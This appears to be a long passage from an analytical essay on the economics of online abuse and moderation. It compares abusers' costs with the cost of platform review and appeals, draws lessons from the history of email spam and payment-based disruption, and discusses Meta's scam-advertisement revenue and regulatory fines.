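If a review costs 60 cents and a mistake costs $6, people should review every case in which the model has more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) studies this choice with review costs from 0.4 to 0.9 times the cost of a mistake. If a review costs 60 cents, a mistake in that range costs between 67 cents and $1.50. This seems low for a post that drives someone out of a job, or for the loss of an account someone has used for years. Assigning a higher cost to mistakes would send more cases to people.

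The platform can send only a small share of cases to human reviewers before the abuser regains the cost advantage. Before appeals, it pays less per abusive post than the abuser's 0.7 cents only if people review no more than about one in 45 of the cases the model reviews. If people review one in ten, the share Meta is aiming for in its review work, the platform pays 3 cents per abusive post, more than four times what the abuser pays.

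The platform also has to choose the right cases. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* found almost no relation between how much people disagreed about a comment and how risky the model's decision was, so the platform can't use one as a substitute for the other. A model might make a confident decision about the friendly post on separate pool hours even though reviewers would disagree about it.

### How appeals bring back the cost of people

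When a model reviews posts, appeals make up more than 99 percent of the platform's cost for an abusive post. TikTok sends appeals to human moderators, and EU law requires staff to supervise them.

The total depends on how many authors appeal and how long each appeal takes. In the table below, a model makes the original decision and removes 40 percent of the abusive posts.

| Appeals | Share of removals appealed | Cost of an appeal | Platform's cost per abusive post |
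|---|---|---|---|
| At Facebook's rate for spam | 3.6% | 20 cents | 0.33 cents |
| At Facebook's rate for all rules | 9.5% | 50 cents | 1.9 cents |
| At Facebook's rate for hateful conduct | 21.4% | $1 | 8.6 cents |
| Same rate, ten seconds of staff time each | 21.4% | 5.6 cents | 0.51 cents |
| Every removal appealed | 100% | $1 | 40 cents |

The appeal rates in the first four rows come from Facebook's EU figures, while the costs are assumptions. If an appeal costs $1, the platform pays more than the abuser once users appeal one in sixty removed posts.

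Appeals seem to be more common than that in TikTok's global figures. According to IT-Online, TikTok removed 184 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, 97 percent of them by automation, and reinstated 8.8 million after review. If all the reinstated videos had been appealed, people appealed at least 4.8 percent of removals, because the 8.8 million excludes unsuccessful appeals.

Abusers may behave differently from other users, though. Many of the reinstated videos probably belonged to people who had done nothing wrong. An operator with throwaway accounts has little reason to appeal and could open another account instead, which would bring q close to zero. Someone who wanted to waste the platform's time could appeal every removal, at least until the platform limited appeals from those accounts.

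Ten seconds of staff time per appeal would keep the platform's cost below the abuser's, but a reviewer can hardly reconsider a subtle post in that time and would mostly just approve the model's decision. Ten seconds may be enough for spam appeals, where the answer is usually obvious.

### Posts that never reach review

A weaker filter lowers the platform's costs. If the chance of review falls from 50 to 5 percent, a platform with human reviewers spends an average of 3 cents on each additional abusive post instead of 30. If the filter never flags the post and nobody reports it, the platform pays only 0.003 cents for screening and has no removal to defend on appeal. The abuser's cost per surviving post also stays at its minimum, and readers bear the harm.

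Subtle posts can cost the platform more than ordinary hateful posts even if fewer of them reach review, because each review takes longer. If one in five is reviewed, at the $3 per review from the earlier example, the average cost per subtle post is 60 cents, twice that of the ordinary hateful posts above. Subtle posts cost the platform less than ordinary ones only if fewer than one in ten reach review.

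Users can raise f by reporting what a filter missed. If the librarian reports all forty messages and three people review each one at the ordinary speed, the platform pays $24, while the harasser paid about $4. Popularity can also trigger a review, as on TikTok, which may send videos with many views to moderators even after its software has found nothing wrong. This limits how far a subtle video can spread, but only after many people have seen it.

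### What trust and safety experts expected

The specialists whom Kelley and colleagues interviewed expected attackers to benefit before defenders did. The researchers, most of them at Google, held five workshops of about six hours each in Asia, Europe and North America. Each workshop covered one kind of abuse and included eight to ten people from companies, universities and civil society.

The costs above suggest why the cost of writing abuse could fall years before the cost of reviewing it. An abuser can discard bad drafts for almost nothing, so a model is useful to them as soon as it writes an acceptable post some of the time. A platform needs a model that is right nearly all the time, because a wrong decision silences someone or leaves abuse online.

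The evidence that defenders will catch up is weaker. Participants had already seen the attacks they described, such as new AI-made abuse images of victims who are now adults, but much of their optimism concerned systems that did not yet exist. The researchers had invited that optimism in one exercise by asking participants to write a story, set two years ahead, in which AI reduced harm. They acknowledge that this design may have influenced what people said, though they tried to offset it with open discussion. The workshops ended in January 2025, before the latest models and price cuts.

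Expectations differed between kinds of abuse.

| Kind of abuse | What the experts expected |
|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | New images overwhelm systems built to recognise old ones |
| Scams | Both sides gain, and the uneasy balance between them continues |
| Election manipulation | Modest change, because attackers already had the advantage |
| Hate and harassment | Failing defences come under more strain, but models that understand nuance could transform them |
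| Violent extremism | Both sides gain at many stages, including propaganda and recruitment |

Costs change most sharply in child safety, because duplicate matching doesn't work on new images. One specialist said workloads sometimes grew by a couple of hundred percent a year while resources hardly grew.

Scammers and platforms already used automation, and scam specialists expected both to use more. Election specialists thought cheaper text would matter less because their main problems were older and partly political. A state that could afford 44 cents a post already had enough propaganda, and a better classifier doesn't resolve who should decide what is true in an election.

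The hate and harassment group came closest to discussing subtle abuse. Some participants hoped models would eventually handle borderline posts, including in languages for which platforms have few moderators. Others thought people would remain essential. In terms of the formula, they disagreed about whether h can fall from 60 cents to a fraction of a cent for posts like the one about the pool.

One participant in that group also warned against giving models all the easy cases, saying that moderators enjoy them and use them to learn a community's boundaries. A platform that automates these cases may have to pay to train moderators separately, which would raise the cost of each remaining human review.

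## How email spam changed when its costs changed

Email spam is the best-measured earlier case of abuse that costs almost nothing to send. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) cites estimates that advertisers pay between $250 and $1,000 to reach a thousand people by post. Spammers could reach a thousand email addresses for about 8 cents. At that price, a campaign can make money even if nearly everyone ignores it, so the sender has no reason to leave anyone out.

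Researchers have broken into spammers' networks, bought their goods and traced their banks, so they can quantify the profits and weak points of email spam. The profits and weak points of abuse on social platforms remain mostly unknown.

### What one campaign earned

Most spam in 2008 came from botnets, networks of computers that criminals control without the owners' knowledge. In a botnet called Storm, some infected computers relayed instructions to the others. Kanich and colleagues ran eight relays and changed the links in the instructions that passed through them, so that people who clicked arrived at harmless copies of the advertised sites. Those people would have received the spam even without the experiment.

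One campaign advertised an online pharmacy that mainly sold Viagra and similar drugs. The researchers followed it for 26 days.

| Stage | Number | Share of emails sent |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347,590,389 | All |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | About 1 in 4 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 1 in 12.4 million |

The copied shop showed an error message when visitors tried to pay, so the researchers counted each attempt as a sale. The 28 orders were worth $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million emails. The relays handled only about 1.5 percent of Storm's computers, so the whole network may have earned around $7,000 a day from the pharmacy, or $3.5 million a year if it had always sent at full speed.

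Hiring someone to send the emails would have cost about $28,000 at the reported price of just under $80 per million, ten times the revenue. A spammer advertising somebody else's shop also usually kept only about half of each sale. Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's operators were selling the drugs themselves, because the pharmacy emails went to nearly the same mix of addresses as the emails that spread Storm to new computers, and only the operators had a reason to spread Storm.

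The researchers warn against applying their sales rate to other campaigns. This one made only 28 sales, a count that chance could produce if the long-run average were from about 19 to 40. Even 40 sales would leave a hired spammer with a heavy loss, so the conclusion that margins were thin seems safe for this campaign.

### What spam cost everyone else

Rao and Reiley (2012) estimate in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the shops they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Spam therefore cost others about $100 for each dollar of revenue it brought in, even after companies had spent heavily on filters.

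The ratio is rough. It compares costs in one country with revenue from all countries, so the worldwide ratio would be higher. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), a commentary by an economist who discussed the paper at a conference, gives the revenue as about $300 million, which would lower the ratio to 67. The costs include the time people spend on spam that gets past filters, and economists can disagree about what a few seconds of attention are worth. The revenue estimate depends on the work of a few research teams that infiltrated spam operations. *Show Me the Money*, by Kanich, Weaver and colleagues, describes knowledge of spam-advertised shops' orders and customers as poor at best.

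If the ratio of 100 held for the Storm campaign, its emails did about $273,000 of harm, or less than a tenth of a cent each, which is too little for any recipient to go to court over. Email providers had more reason to act, because each received millions of these messages and could lose customers whose inboxes filled with spam.

In the earlier worked comparison, a platform with human reviewers pays 43 times as much as an abuser for each additional post. That ratio leaves out harm to readers, which Rao and Reiley include in theirs, and it divides by the abuser's costs, whereas they divide by spammers' revenue. Comparing the two ratios therefore can't show whether spam or subtle abuse is worse.

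### Filters that read the message

Early filters looked for particular words, and spammers changed the spelling. By the early 2000s, many filters calculated probabilities instead, using Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. The filter learns from old emails how often each word appears in spam and in wanted mail. For each word in a new email, it then calculates

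new odds of spam = old odds × (share of spam with the word / share of wanted mail with the word)

If "pills" appears in 5 percent of spam and 0.1 percent of wanted mail, the word multiplies the odds that an email is spam by 50. If "pharmacy" multiplies them by another 20, an email that started at even odds and contains both words has odds of 1,000 to 1 of being spam. The method treats words as independent, which they aren't, but it worked well and adapted as users marked new messages as spam.

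Spammers responded by varying the text. By 2008, Storm's software composed a different message for each address from templates and word lists. Spammers could therefore vary text cheaply long before language models. The variation made copies harder to match, but filters could still look for the product name and shop link that each message had to include.

Subtle abuse lacks these signs. In the post about separate pool hours, every word is about as common in harmless posts as in hateful ones, so each would leave the odds that the post is hateful roughly unchanged. A language model can judge the meaning of the whole post, but *SoftHateBench* found that such models often miss hostility the writer leaves unstated.

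### Filters that look at the sender

Email providers also began to judge senders. Shared blacklists recorded the internet addresses of computers that had sent spam, and mail servers refused messages from those addresses. Kanich and colleagues describe how this pushed spammers towards botnets, because a newly hijacked home computer has no record of sending spam.

Of the 40,864 computers in the Storm botnet that reported on their deliveries, 81 percent appeared on one large blacklist. Most were already listed before the researchers saw them receive instructions to send spam, and the rest were added a median of an hour and a half later. Storm replaced blacklisted computers by infecting new ones, using emails disguised as electronic postcards to trick people into installing its software. About one in 265,000 of these emails led to an installation, and the researchers estimate that such campaigns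 could add 3,500 to 8,500 computers a day.

Email also lets anyone put a false sender's address on a message. To address this, the owner of a domain such as example.com can now publish authentication records that let a receiving server check whether a message really came from there. Spammers can authenticate mail from domains they register themselves, so a valid signature doesn't show that a message is wanted, but it gives the provider a stable name to attach a reputation to. Since February 2024, Gmail has required anyone who sends its users more than 5,000 messages a day to authenticate them and keep spam complaints below 0.3 percent.

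Together, these filters stopped nearly all spam at the largest providers. To measure this, the Storm researchers added their own test accounts to the botnet's address lists. About one pharmacy email in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, one in 58,000 at Yahoo, and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at their university let through one in 760. The researchers caution that results from one campaign aren't enough to rank the services.

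Much of the pharmacy's trade probably came from the many smaller mail systems that had no effective filter. The response rate was lowest in the United States and highest in India, Pakistan and Bulgaria, where people were also more likely to open the fake postcards. The researchers therefore attribute most of the difference between countries to filters and public awareness, and less of it to interest in the drugs. Platforms with few moderators for Arabic or Turkish leave a similar gap, although a person who reads only Turkish can't avoid it by switching providers, as an email user could.

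### CAPTCHAs and the people who solve them

Spammers could also send from free email accounts, which providers protected with CAPTCHAs. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as a row of distorted letters, that is easy for people and meant to be hard for software. Businesses soon began passing the puzzles to low-paid workers and selling the answers, for about $1 per thousand in 2010.

Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, treat a CAPTCHA as a price, which works if a solution costs more than the abuser can earn from what the CAPTCHA protects. At $1 per thousand solutions, a spammer who earned $7.86 per million emails would have to send about 127 from each new account to recover the 0.1 cents spent on its CAPTCHA. A provider that closed accounts before then would make them unprofitable. Without a CAPTCHA, the provider would have to catch every account immediately to achieve the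 same result.

A blog post about the study, *Economics of CAPTCHA* (2010), quotes its conclusion that the puzzles add friction to the attacker's business, reducing the need for heavier defences that cost more and bother more honest users. According to the study, the puzzles will probably become less effective over time. At the 2010 price, the harasser who needs forty accounts would pay 4 cents for the puzzles, compared with about $4 for the phone verifications.

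### Shutting down the hosts

Spammers needed computers to control their botnets and run their shops. In November 2008, two internet companies cut off McColo, a Californian hosting firm whose machines controlled several of the largest botnets. Spam worldwide fell by at least half almost overnight, but it was back near its old level by the following spring, after the operators had moved elsewhere.

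Spammers could also move their shops easily. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) found that a domain name often cost less than $1 in bulk, and a virtual server with a host that ignored complaints as little as $30 a month. A spammer whose site was taken down could still lose customers, because some people visited long after receiving the email. In the Storm study, a tenth of the visits to the pharmacy came between a week and a month after the email.

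The McColo shutdown greatly reduced spam for several months. For a lasting effect, defenders had to disrupt something that spammers couldn't replace so quickly.

### Paying with computer time

Another idea was to make bulk email expensive to send. In 1992, the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that senders' computers should have to solve a small mathematical problem for each message. The delay would not be noticeable to someone writing to a few friends, but sending millions of messages would require a great many computers.

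Adam Back's Hashcash, from 1997, is the best-known version. The sender's computer combines details of the message with a number and computes a hash of the result. Nobody can predict the hash without computing it, so the computer tries different numbers until the hash begins with, for example, 20 zero bits. This takes about a million attempts on average, because each bit has an even chance of being zero. The recipient's computer can check the result with one calculation. Requiring another zero bit doubles the sender's work without adding to the recipient's.

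By the Storm figures, a very small price per message would have made spam unprofitable for a spammer who paid for computers. Suppose a computer costs $1 a day and each message takes one second of computing. The computer can send 86,400 messages a day, so a million messages cost $11.57, more than the $7.86 they earn.

But botnet operators don't pay for the computers they use. Suppose they control a million computers and the aim is to cut spam from 120 billion messages a day (an estimate from 2008) to one billion. Each hijacked computer must then send no more than 1,000 messages a day, so each message has to take 86 seconds of computing. A school emailing 5,000 parents would have to run one computer for five days.

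Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton made a much more careful calculation in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004). They worked out how hard the puzzle would have to be to stop spam, both from spammers' profits and from the number of hijacked computers available, and got similar answers. They then looked at how much email the customers of a large internet provider sent, and found that a puzzle that hard would have prevented a significant number of honest senders from carrying on as before.

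Recipients could exempt senders they already know from the puzzles, which would help the school more than a shop that answers questions from new customers all day. The spammer may also have better equipment than the shop, since anyone who solves puzzles in bulk can buy hardware designed for it.

Computational postage would be even less effective against harassment. At 86 seconds a message, sending forty messages to a librarian takes about an hour of computer time, and the harasser can do something else while waiting. A sign-up fee would also do little to deter someone who sends so few messages.

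### Following the money

Levchenko and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that was hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010, identified the shops behind them, and made more than 100 purchases.

A sale made through spam depended on many separate services, as one purchase shows. A botnet sent an email advertising Viagra. The link led to a domain registered in Russia, with a name server in China, and the shop itself ran on a machine in Brazil. The payment page came from Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and the pills arrived from India ten days later.

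The researchers judged each part by what its loss would cost the spammer:

damage = cost of a replacement + sales lost while finding one

The next table combines their figures with those of McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*.

| What the spammer loses | Cost of a replacement | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Often under $1 | Minutes |
| Server with a tolerant host | From $30 a month | Short |
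| 1,000 hijacked computers | $5–$10 in Asia, about $200 in Western countries | Short |
| Account for taking card payments | Possibly hundreds of thousands of dollars in withheld revenue | Five days to several weeks |

Losing card payments is expensive for a risky merchant because the bank commonly holds back 10 percent of the revenue for three to six months to cover refunds, and the merchant can forfeit that money if someone reports a crime. Few banks want such customers. In the study, three banks handled the payments for more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods, and one of them, in Azerbaijan, handled over 60 percent.

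Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American banks refuse card payments to a list of banks that served shops advertised by spam. Investigators could update the list with a few test purchases, which would take less time and money than a shop would need to open an account at a new bank.

### What happened when the banks came under pressure

Card companies and the owners of counterfeited brands soon tried something close to this. Visa tightened its rules for online pharmacies in June 2011 and raised its fines. Brand owners bought fake versions of their own products and sent the evidence to the card company, which identified the seller's bank and could fine the bank if it failed to act.

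McCoy and colleagues measured the effect by trying to place 676 orders over two years with shops belonging to 40 sales networks, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling counterfeit software. The clearest change came in software, after a large manufacturer began complaining systematically in November 2011. Networks that had relied on four banks moved to eleven others, and refused payments became common. Over the two years, 45 percent of software orders failed, compared with 32 percent of drug orders. The researchers conclude that the campaign devastated card sales of counterfeit software.

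A Latvian bank that several software sellers used collapsed at about the same time for unrelated reasons, so the complaints can't explain every change. Some orders also failed because sellers had learned to recognise investigators and turned them away. Still, the researchers had records of when the complaints arrived, and sellers discussed their payment problems in forums the team was reading. This makes the case that the complaints had an effect much stronger than the timing alone would.

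Results were weaker for drugs, where McCoy and colleagues describe the complaints as less carefully executed. Some networks closed, some took up riskier ways of getting paid, and fewer visitors completed an order. Other networks moved from banks in Azerbaijan and Latvia to banks in Georgia, Mauritius and China. A defender therefore has to keep making test purchases and complaints. The software manufacturer had a commercial reason to pay for this work because the counterfeits competed with its products.

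Google (2015) adopted the same approach to other abuse. Its security team had found that criminals adapted to each new safeguard or moved to systems without it, so the team also began targeting their suppliers and finances. It credits this work with making Google accounts 30 to 40 percent more expensive on the black market.

Sellers have more ways to avoid banks now than in 2012, because cryptocurrency lets them receive money without a merchant account. This helps investment scammers, who can take weeks to persuade one person to buy it. Cryptocurrency is probably less useful to a shop that needs a stranger to spend $100 on impulse.

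### Spam written by language models

By April 2025, language models were writing about 51 percent of the spam in a large sample studied by researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda, a security company. The share was only about 14 percent for business email compromise, in which a scammer poses as a manager or supplier and asks an employee for a payment. The researchers trained software to recognise machine-written text, and could check how often it raised false alarms using emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

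The sample contained only emails that Barracuda had detected, so the study shows that a filter can catch a great deal of machine-written spam, but not how much gets through. Good detection would not be surprising, because a pharmacy advertisement reworded by a model still has the same link and sender, and must still be sent to millions of people. Spammers could already vary their wording easily, and models mostly gave them better prose.

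Fluent prose matters more in business email compromise. The message may be a single polite sentence to one person, with no link, sent from an account the scammer has taken over. The text looks like ordinary office correspondence, though filters can still check whether the sender's address is new or the account activity is unusual. The FBI recorded about $2.8 billion in reported losses from this fraud in 2024, roughly 14 times the yearly revenue that Rao and Reiley estimated for spam. Victims lose far more per message than recipients of pharmacy spam do, so a scammer can profit by writing to only a few people and taking care over each message.

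### How far the comparison holds

Spam depended on several things that defenders could attack. The table shows which of them other kinds of abuse share.

| Kind of abuse | Needs a link or a reply | Needs a payment | Needs huge volume | Recipients agree it is unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy spam | Yes | From the recipient | Yes | Nearly always |
| Scams | Yes | From the victim | Often | Yes, once they recognise it |
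| Fake reviews | No | From the business that orders them | Sometimes | Yes, but they can't recognise it |
| Political manipulation | No | From a sponsor, if at all | Often | No |
| Harassment | No | No | No | The target does, others may not |

Scams are the closest match to email spam. The scammer has to collect money, so banks and payment companies can intervene even when no filter recognises the message. Fake reviews contain no link and ask the reader for nothing, but their sellers still have to find customers and take payment. An investigator can therefore pose as a customer, as investigators did when they bought counterfeit software.

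A political campaign doesn't have to recover its costs. The Moldovan network paid people every month, and investigators who can trace such payments may find the organisers. A government that uses its own staff can avoid that risk. The campaign also won't stop because few readers respond, since its sponsor may not know how many people it persuaded.

The volume of messages determines how good a filter has to be. If filters had let only a tenth as much of Storm's spam reach people, its revenue would have dropped to about 79 cents per million emails, and the operators might have given up. But if a platform stops nine in ten of a harasser's messages, the harasser can send 400 to get 40 through, which costs only $40 even with a new 10-cent account for each message.

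Agreement among recipients helped email providers more than any single technique. When millions of people mark the same advertisement as spam, they give the provider free and fairly reliable training data. But people who find the pool post hateful would report it, while its supporters might report the replies. A platform that trained its filter on such reports could end up enforcing the views of whichever side complained more.

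Filtering mistakes also do less harm in email. A wrongly filtered message usually goes to a folder where the recipient can find it, and the sender can phone them instead, whereas a removed post disappears for everyone. Email providers could therefore filter more strictly than a platform reasonably can when moderating political argument.

Levchenko and colleagues' test can still be applied to subtle abuse. It counts the cost of replacing what was blocked plus what the abuser loses in the meantime. New text costs a fraction of a cent and a new account about 10 cents, so blocking either does little lasting damage. An account with a real audience sold for hundreds of dollars or took months to build, so it is an influence campaign's closest equivalent to the bank that handled spammers' payments. Closing forty such accounts would probably harm a campaign more than deleting forty thousand posts.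 A harasser who writes from empty accounts has nothing comparable to lose, except perhaps a personal account that the platform can link to the others.

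## How much platforms choose to spend and who bears the rest

A company that cares only about profit keeps spending on moderation until the next dollar would save it less than a dollar. The savings come from keeping users and advertisers who would otherwise leave, and from avoiding fines. Harm to anyone else affects the company's spending only if it would drive away users or advertisers or lead to fines.

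The table below uses invented numbers for a platform that buys moderation in blocks of $10 million a year. It leaves out fines.

| Block | What the platform gains from users and advertisers | Harm to users and others prevented |
|---|---|---|
| First | $30 million | $80 million |
| Second | $14 million | $50 million |
| Third | $8 million | $30 million |
| Fourth | $4 million | $15 million |
| Fifth | $2 million | $7 million |

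The platform stops after the second block because the third would cost $10 million and bring in only $8 million. If the harm prevented to users were also counted, the third block would be worth $38 million and the fourth $19 million, and only the fifth would cost more than it is worth. By stopping at two, the platform allows $45 million of harm that another $20 million of spending would have prevented.

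A possible fine increases the company's gain from extra spending by the size of the fine multiplied by the reduction in the chance of paying it. If the fine is $100 million, the company will buy the third block if that lowers the chance by more than two percentage points, and the fourth if that lowers it by more than six.

Platforms probably gain less from moderating subtle abuse. A screenshot of a car advertisement beside a slur can start a boycott, but the same advertisement beside a friendly post about separate pool hours would not embarrass anyone.

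### Whether abuse drives users away

Some abuse may increase a platform's income. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues tested this in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* with people who agreed to install a browser extension. For six weeks, it hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group of them.

According to the paper's first version, from 2022, this group viewed 23 percent less content on Facebook, not counting the posts the extension hid, and 9.2 percent fewer advertisements on Twitter. Their own posts also became less toxic. In a later survey experiment, the researchers found that toxic content makes people curious, and that what holds people's attention doesn't necessarily make them better off.

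Twitter earned about $4.5 billion from advertising in 2021, so a 9.2 percent loss across the platform would have cost it roughly $400 million a year. That is several times what Tonneau and colleagues estimate it would cost to review hate speech in English. The real loss would probably be smaller, because advertisers would bid more for the remaining space and some would pay extra for a calmer site. Six weeks is also too short to tell whether toxicity eventually drives people away. The extension relied on an automatic toxicity score that responds mainly to open insults, so the result provides little evidence about subtle abuse.

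In *The Economics of Content Moderation*, Jiménez-Durán reported randomly chosen hateful tweets to Twitter, which made Twitter more likely to remove them. The people who posted the tweets were no less active afterwards and no less likely to post hate again, but the people they had attacked became more active. This is compatible with the result above, because many onlookers may read more when a thread turns nasty, while the few people it targets withdraw.

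His model treats moderation as a way to improve the product, which attracts more activity and earns more from advertising. In a second experiment, changing people's beliefs about how much content the platform removed didn't change how much they valued using social media. He concludes that the amount of moderation that is best for a platform's profits could also be best for society if harm outside the platform is small. That condition may hold for a rude argument about football, but it fails if hate speech contributes to violence or drives someone out of a job.

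### Advertising, subscriptions and better filters

A platform's source of income also affects how much it moderates. *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2022) compares platforms funded by advertising with those funded by subscriptions. Users in the model hold views that range from moderate to extreme. They enjoy posting and reading, but extreme posts put other users off. The platform decides how much to remove, using technology that makes mistakes.

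A platform funded by advertising is more likely to moderate at all than one funded by subscriptions, because removing the worst posts attracts more people to show advertisements to. But it moderates more leniently, because every user it drives away is a lost viewer. A subscription platform can make up for losing some users if the others will pay more for the remaining content.

Whether a platform earns its money from subscriptions or advertising affects its incentive to improve filters. In the economic model, a subscription platform always gains from better technology because it can charge users for the improvement. An advertising platform may not gain, because a delighted user and a barely satisfied one can bring in the same advertising income. Most large social platforms rely on advertising, so cheaper and better language models may not lead them to catch much more abuse.

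The model is a poor guide to subtle abuse in two respects. It ranks posts by how extreme they are, but the pool post and the fake restaurant review look moderate. It also leaves out organised abusers who change their methods when the filter improves.

### When removing a post changes what people do

The benefit of moderation also depends on how readers react to it. Kominers and Shapiro (2026) ask in *Robust Content Moderation* when a moderator can change people's actions in a way that they can't undo. In their model, a sender may know some fact, a moderator can block, label or rewrite the sender's message, and a reader then decides what to do.

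The moderator can do this only by removing information. If a platform deletes correct instructions for building a bomb, a reader who wants to build one can't, whatever they think of the platform. Rewriting a message doesn't remove information if readers can recover the original. For example, if a platform swapped "safe" and "unsafe" in every message, anyone who knew could swap them back. In the paper's terms, a policy removes information if nobody can recreate the original pattern of messages from the moderated one, even by adding random noise.

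A baseless claim that a vaccine is dangerous contains no information about the vaccine, so removing the claim takes no such information away from readers. Readers who distrust the platform can ignore a warning label. If the platform blocks the claim, they can still refuse the vaccine, as they would have after reading it.

Kominers and Shapiro use this to explain part of the history of platform rules. Most platforms banned spam and the posting of private information at launch or soon after. Rules on misinformation and fact-checking came later, and X and Meta have since dropped or greatly reduced fact-checking by outside organisations. The paper acknowledges that cost is another explanation, because fact-checking takes paid human work. The theory also describes what readers could do, which may differ from what they actually do. In survey experiments, people, including many who have little trust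 in fact-checkers, tend to believe a statement less when it carries a warning.

The result applies differently to the three running examples of subtle abuse. The pool post expresses an attitude, so deleting it may not change how its readers treat their neighbours. Removing fake restaurant reviews makes the real ones more useful, but only to diners who trust the platform to distinguish real reviews from fake ones. The messages to the librarian harm her when she reads them, so blocking them helps her regardless of what anyone believes. The paper accounts for this last case by treating a message's wording and the reader's later actions as separate goals.

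A moderator also has to remove the same information in every form it could take. Language models make this harder because they can easily disguise or encode text. But a company that controls a model can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it, which nobody can do with a human author. Removing material from the training data is difficult, though, and can make the model worse.

The theory also covers "flooding the zone", in which a politician or government puts out so many messages that people miss an unwelcome one. This works like censorship when attention is limited. A leader who gets everyone talking about something else hides experts' finding that the economy is doing badly, whereas a leader who publicly disputes the finding also spreads it. Cheap text generation makes the extra messages almost free to produce, but people still have to see them.

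### Meta's scam advertisements

Meta's handling of scam advertisements is an unusually well-documented case of a company weighing such costs. Reuters obtained internal documents from several parts of the company and began publishing its findings in November 2025. The reports appear in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10 percent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It estimated that every day users saw 15 billion scam advertisements with clear signs of fraud. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the 10 percent figure "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but he declined to give a corrected figure.

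According to one document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements that carried the most legal risk, such as those impersonating a brand or a public figure. The document said this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. According to another document, the company expected penalties of up to $1 billion, a seventh of a year's income from these advertisements. The first document also said that the company's leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to. Stone denied that this was company policy.

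Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95 percent certain of fraud. The value judgement behind such a threshold can be calculated. If p is the probability of fraud, H the harm from leaving a scammer active and V the harm from banning an honest advertiser, a ban does more good than harm when

p × H > (1 − p) × V

A 95 percent certainty threshold for banning suspected scammers makes sense only to someone who thinks banning one honest business is as bad as leaving 19 scammers active. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50 percent.

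Meta made suspected scammers below the threshold pay more to win the auctions in which companies bid to show advertisements. This works like the tax economists often recommend on activities that harm others, except that Meta keeps the money. Stone said tests showed fewer reports of scams and slightly lower advertising revenue.

In the first half of 2025, managers also barred the team vetting suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost more than 0.15 percent of revenue, or about $135 million. Honest advertisements blocked by mistake counted towards the limit, so a less accurate filter would use it up sooner. Stone said that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

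Some of the advertisements, like subtle abuse, broke no written rule. Police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams, and its staff found that only 23 percent broke the company's policies. The rest included fake concert tickets and implausible discounts on designer clothes. Hiring more reviewers would not have removed these without a change in the rules.

The clearest evidence that Meta could have done more comes from its business with Chinese advertisers, which brought in more than $18 billion in 2024. In the second half of that year, a special team cut the share of this revenue that came from scams and other banned advertisements from 19 to 9 percent. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 percent. The documents link the decision to a change of strategy and to comments from Mark Zuckerberg. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that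 Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

Meta says the leaked documents give a selective picture, which could be true of any leak. It also says user reports of scam advertisements fell by 58 percent over 18 months. But reports are a weak measure because people may stop filing them. Meta's staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of valid reports about scam messages. Meta planned to gradually reduce the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025 and 5.8 percent in 2027.

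The conflict of interest is stronger with scam ads than with ordinary posts because a scammer pays Meta directly, while the pool post earns the platform only revenue from the ads shown around it.

### Maximum fines and actual ones

Rhode Island sued Meta in October 2026, alleging that the company profits from scam advertisements and helped create some of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*).

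The EU followed on 3 December with the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which accuses Meta of failing to assess the risk of scam advertisements or act effectively against it. The Commission wants Meta to check who its advertisers are, exchange warnings with banks, make bulk reporting easier, and give human reviewers enough training and resources. Meta rejected the findings and said it had removed 16 million accounts tied to scams in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

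If the Commission confirms its findings, it could fine Meta more than $12 billion, because the Act allows fines of up to 6 percent of annual revenue and Meta's revenue was more than $200 billion in 2025. Actual fines have been much smaller.

| Law | Maximum fine | Fines so far |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | 6% of worldwide turnover | X, €120 million (December 2025); Temu, €200 million (May 2026); AliExpress, €550 million (July 2026) |
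| UK Online Safety Act | 10% of worldwide revenue | 31 fines on 11 providers, just over £7 million in total (by October 2026) |

Jahangir (2026) reports the EU fines in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*. The Commission fined X for breaching transparency rules on its paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The other two cases concerned illegal or unsafe goods, so none of the fines was for leaving up hateful or harassing posts.

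The AliExpress decision is still relevant to moderation budgets. According to CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*, the company had not properly assessed whether it had enough staff to review suspicious listings and had overestimated how well its detection system worked. The European Commission could apply the same reasoning to a social platform that replaces reviewers with software. AliExpress plans to appeal (Oelofse, 2026, *AliExpress hit with record EU fine*).

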